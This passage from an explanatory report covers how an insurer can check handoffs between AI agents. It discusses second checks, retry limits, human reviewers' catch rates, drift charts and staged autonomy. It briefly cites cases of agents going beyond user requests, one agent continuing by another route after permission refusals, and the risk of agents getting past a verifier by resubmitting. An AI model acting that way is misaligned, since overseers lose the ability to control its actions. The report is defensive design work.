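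| Separate retrieval | A document that the assessor failed to find | Both searches use the same incomplete records | Catches it if the search finds the amendment |
| Recomputation in code | Mistakes in arithmetic or in applying a rule | The code uses the assessor's wrong inputs | Catches it only if the code gets the excess from the database |
| Hidden rationale | Anchoring on the assessor's explanation | The checker makes the same mistake unaided | None by itself |
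| Human expert | Errors common to language models | The expert sees the same file or trusts the assessor | May catch it by noticing that something is missing |

Separate retrieval is the obvious choice for Fault 4, but the checker's search has to use different records from the assessor's. If both searches use the same index and someone forgot to add the amendment to it, neither will find the amendment, whichever models the insurer uses.

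A human expert knows things that are not in the file or the rules. An experienced claims handler might notice that the customer's premium fell at the last renewal, which often means the excess went up, and phone the broker to ask. But people can be misled too. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw no explanation. The claims handler should therefore read the documents before seeing the assessor's answer. Experts are also slow and expensive, so the insurer should save them for unclear or costly claims.

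An adversary may target the checker as well as the assessor, which is another reason to avoid giving two checkers the same weakness.

The insurer can measure independence with the test from the previous section, in which its check missed 72 outdated excesses and 8 wrong causes out of 300 inserted faults. It should run each candidate second check on those 80 cases, and on correct claims to count false alarms. If a database query catches 68 of the 72 outdated excesses and none of the wrong causes, the two checks together miss 4 + 8 = 12 of the 300 faults, or 4% instead of 27%. With only 72 cases, the query's true miss rate for outdated excesses could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%, so the insurer should add new cases as it finds them.

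## Deciding what happens after a check

A check at a handoff can end in a pass, a failure or an uncertain result. The insurer has to choose a response to each before the system goes live, and shouldn't leave that choice to the agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, because an agent making that decision could decide that its action doesn't need approval.

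### Matching the response to the fault

| Response | When it fits | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The message passed, and the insurer can undo the next step | The software marks the claim as ready for payment |
| Retry, with a limit | The agent already has what it needs to correct the mistake | The assessor wrote "about 4,300" (Fault 1) or didn't deduct the excess (Fault 2) |
| Quarantine | The message may carry an attack | The plumber's report contains hidden text about another claim |
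| Roll back | Other work already depends on a wrong message | A draft letter and a budget entry use the wrong amount |
| Reduce authority | One agent keeps making the same kind of mistake | The assessor has stopped searching for amendments |
| Ask a person | The evidence conflicts or the decision takes judgement | The assessor reports a burst pipe and the checker finds a slow leak (Fault 3) |

Quarantine keeps the message for an investigation but prevents any agent from reading or acting on it. A retry would be the wrong response to hidden text, because the assessor would read the same report again.

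Some faults need more than one response. If a database query reveals the $1,000 excess in Fault 4, a retry with the amendment attached corrects that claim. But the assessor may have overlooked other amendments, so the insurer should hold the assessor's recent assessments until someone has compared them with the database.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person by default when a result is uncertain. The insurer should certainly follow this advice before making a payment. If the next step is easy to undo, such as drafting a letter, the software could instead forward the message with a warning.

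In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces most of the user's approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier can refuse a handoff when one agent delegates a task to another. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning. Refusing the handoff loses little because no work has been done yet, whereas discarding the results could waste an hour of good work. The insurer's payment agent shouldn't accept a warning, though, because it has to either pay or not pay.

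### How many retries to allow

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested retries with two small open-weight models that acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A verifier (the same model with different instructions) could reject an action up to three times in a row. More than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of consecutive rejections ended after a single rejection. The agent reached the limit of three in 28 episodes, and only one of those succeeded. The verifier gave the same reason each time, so more retries would probably not have helped.

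After the third rejection, the software in this experiment accepted the agent's last proposal so that the episode could continue. That was reasonable in a simulation, where the researchers counted any resulting violation. In a real system, an agent could get past the check by repeatedly submitting proposals, so the final rejection should instead stop the process or send the decision to a person.

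The limit should also cover the whole task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The session limit catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones. A limit also helps against an attacker. In the earlier example, 22 attempts gave a 90% chance that at least one would pass, and a limit of three attempts would reduce that chance to 27%.

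### Reducing an agent's authority

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to set up rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The restriction can be narrow. For example, if the assessor keeps missing amendments, it can still write assessments, but the authorisation service stops letting it make payments without Dana's approval. A person should restore the permission after finding out what went wrong.

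Automation matters here because agents act quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to read an alert. The trade publication MeriTalk reports a similar argument from Nitin Pillai of Appgate, a security company with a commercial interest in the matter, since it is developing an automatic kill switch for agents. Pillai would still keep people involved for mission-critical systems, so that a false alarm doesn't shut one down. That exception is sensible, because pausing an agent that runs a hospital's oxygen supply could kill someone, whereas pausing the payment agent for an hour would only be a nuisance.

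### Why a pass should not release an irreversible payment

Passing a check makes an error less likely, but an error that gets through is just as expensive. A pass also gives little assurance against an attacker, who can choose messages likely to pass. If the action is irreversible, the insurer loses its later chances to catch the mistake, such as a customer complaint or an audit.

Semantic checks can also treat a hint of permission as actual permission. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code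 change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history.

The insurer should therefore treat a passed semantic check as one condition among several. The payment also has to fit the signed grant and stay below a limit, and a large payment needs a person's approval. The insurer can also make payments easier to undo by scheduling them for the next morning, so that if someone finds an error in the afternoon, the payment can be cancelled before the money is sent.

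### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth paying for when:

probability of error × loss from the error > cost of the review

This assumes that the review catches the error. In the test from the section on measurement, the probability of an error was 19% for flagged messages and 0.31% for passed ones, and ten minutes of a reviewer's time cost about $8. Suppose the insurer also counts the delay to the customer, which brings the full cost to $15.

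| | Expected loss if an error costs $500 | Expected loss if an error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (19% wrong) | about $95 | about $9,500 |
| Passed (0.31% wrong) | about $1.56 | about $156 |

The insurer should review flagged messages but not passed ones if an error could cost $500, and review both if it could cost $50,000. Reviewing a passed message breaks even when the potential loss is about $4,800, so the existing rule that a person approves payments above $5,000 is about right if an error could cost the whole payment.

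The rule uses an average probability, so it doesn't apply to a claim that the insurer suspects is an attack. It also ignores what the insurer learns from a review. Reviewing a random sample of passed messages costs more than it saves directly, but without the sample the insurer wouldn't know whether 0.31% is still correct.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Human reviewers often miss the error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding session. Partway through, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

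This data comes from a company and supports its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. But users of the real product also approve 97% of prompts.

To allow for imperfect reviewers, the insurer should multiply the expected loss by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, reviewing a flagged $500 error is worth only about $13, less than the $15 it costs. The reviewer has to catch at least 16% of errors for the review to be worth its cost. A claims handler who reads a file for ten minutes should catch a much larger share than a tester clicking through commands, but the insurer should measure the handler's catch rate.

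Anthropic's figures also show that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

The reviewers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) were more careful. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task.

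| How the participant supervised | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Decided only what a model escalated | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | about 40% |

These participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because they saw few prompts, the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal. The model in the second group escalated all seven unrequested actions, so a person had approved every one that went through. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have wanted some of these actions, since most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so the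 insurer shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the reviews work.

People who tire of prompts also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

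The insurer can ask for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. It always blocks some actions, always allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. Each prompt should also state the consequence, such as "Pay $4,300 to the policyholder", and show the plumber's finding and the current excess beside it.

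Some products let the agent escalate when its confidence is low, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Like the option to report missing information, this kind of escalation helps only with problems that the agent detects.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose reviewers approve everything is effectively running without approval, even if the policy requires it. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and giving them some proposals with deliberate errors, which the software blocks even if the reviewer approves them. The insurer could put a few claims with deliberate errors in Dana's queue each month and use the share she catches in the review rule.

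### What checks cost in time, tokens and lost work

The time and expense of an automatic check depend heavily on the method. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), a small model took about 5 milliseconds to score a message, while a GPT-5 agent took almost 8 seconds to plan its work. The system's verifier, which sampled five answers for every piece of work, used most of the time and tokens. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a single verifier could multiply latency by up to 28.9 and cost by up to 53.2. These were the worst cases in tests on small open-weight models, and the more expensive verifiers weren't always more accurate.

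Ro and colleagues reduced the overhead of checking in two ways. First, they inserted faults at different steps to find where errors did the most damage. Errors in the last step were the worst because no later step could correct them, followed by errors in the first step and then in steps that combined many inputs. Their system checks steps in that order until the budget runs out. Second, the agents continue working while a check runs. If the verifier changes the result significantly, the system rolls back to the last verified output and repeats the later steps. This made the whole process up to 48.7% faster than waiting for each check, and accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no checks.

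For the insurer, this suggests checking the reader agent's facts and the final payment request most carefully. While a check runs, the insurer could draft the customer's letter but shouldn't send the letter or the money, because it couldn't undo either.

A verifier can block almost every forbidden action while agents still complete very few tasks within the rules. In Sah and colleagues' tests, the verifier intercepted 94% of the shop agent's forbidden actions with one model, but the agents rarely found a permitted way to finish. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule never exceeded 5.3%, and adding a planner and a verifier multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. The models were small and mostly failed without a verifier too, so stronger agents would probably recover more often.

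Tokens used for checking could instead help the agent do its job better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this tradeoff with a fixed token budget that must cover the agent's work, the summary it receives, the verifier and one retry. In this model, a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than the agent would have avoided by using those tokens for its own work.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. Anthropic's classifier first applies a fast filter, which flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. A slower second stage then rechecks the flagged actions. It cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on 52 unwanted actions from 6.6% to 17%. If every false alarm ended the job, even a 0.4% rate would end about 55% of jobs with 200 independent actions (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to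 one retry, so most of these jobs can still finish.

### Monitoring drift across many handoffs

A check on one message can't reveal a slow change in the agent that writes them. A cumulative-sum chart can, because it adds up small deviations from a baseline. Suppose that a check rejected 2% of the assessor's messages when the insurer approved it. Every week, the insurer calculates:

new sum = old sum + this week's rejection rate − baseline − allowance

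If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero. The allowance, here 0.5 percentage points, stops small random changes from adding up. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 3 points.

| Week | Rejection rate | Rate − 2 − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2 | 5 |

In week four the sum is exactly 3, so the alarm comes in week five. An alarm set to go off at a weekly rate of 5% would not have gone off by then. The chart also detects small, lasting changes. If the rate rose to 3% and stayed there, the sum would grow by 0.5 a week and trigger the alarm in the seventh week.

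The settings have to suit the number of handoffs. With 1,000 handoffs a week, chance alone typically moves a 2% rate by about 0.4 points, which the allowance mostly absorbs. With 100 a week, chance moves the rate by about 1.4 points, and the chart would produce many false alarms.

The baseline should stay fixed until a person approves a new one. If the software instead used the previous week's rate as the baseline, the calculation in week three would be 3.5 − 3 − 0.5 = 0, and weeks four and five would also add nothing. The sum would stay at 0.5, and the rejection rate could rise by half a point every week without causing an alarm. A baseline that averages the last few months would move more slowly, but it would still rise with the drift.

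The rejection rate can stay almost constant while more errors get through. In the earlier example, 1% of messages were wrong, and the check caught 70% of those and falsely flagged 3% of the correct ones, so it flagged 3.67% of all messages. If errors doubled to 2% and the check's catch rate halved to 35%, it would flag 3.64%. The rate would barely change, but the share of messages that are wrong and pass would rise from 0.3% to 1.3%. This could happen if the assessor started to make a kind of mistake that the check doesn't cover, such as ignoring amendments.

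The insurer should therefore keep a separate chart for each type of fault, and a second set to detect falling rates, since a sudden lack of rejections may mean the check has stopped working. Every week, it should also run the 50 old claims from the assessor's baseline, along with some inserted faults. The correct answers don't change, so a change in the results means the assessor or the checker has changed.

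### Reversibility and staged autonomy

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that worked. They also recommend giving agents access and autonomy in stages, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw that autonomy.

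The insurer could use four stages:

1. The assessor writes assessments that nobody acts on, and the insurer compares them with its claims handlers' decisions.
2. The agents prepare payments, and a person approves each one.
3. The system pays claims below $1,000 that pass every check, and a person approves the rest.
4. The limit rises to $5,000.

Each step up should require evidence, such as 1,000 independently reviewed assessments without an error. An alarm on the chart should move the assessor back a stage automatically. Returning to an earlier version of the assessor prevents further mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid, so the insurer should also recheck every claim settled since the drift began.

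The main objection is that heavy checking removes the benefit of using agents. Ro and colleagues consider the cost of verifying every step prohibitive. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is human oversight that can't keep up with the agents. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which suggests that constant approvals slow people down. But the users who adopted it may already have been more productive, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

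The objection holds if every handoff gets the same check. If a person reviewed all 10,000 handoffs at $15 each, the insurer would spend $150,000 to prevent at most $50,000 in losses. Reviewing only the 367 flagged messages would cost about $5,500 and prevent up to $35,000 in losses. Signatures, schemas and database queries add almost no delay, so the objection hardly applies to them.

Some tasks will still need a careful human review every time, because an error would be very expensive and impossible to undo. For these tasks, the agent saves only the time it takes to prepare the decision. If that saving doesn't cover the cost of the agent and its checks, the insurer should leave the task to its claims handlers.
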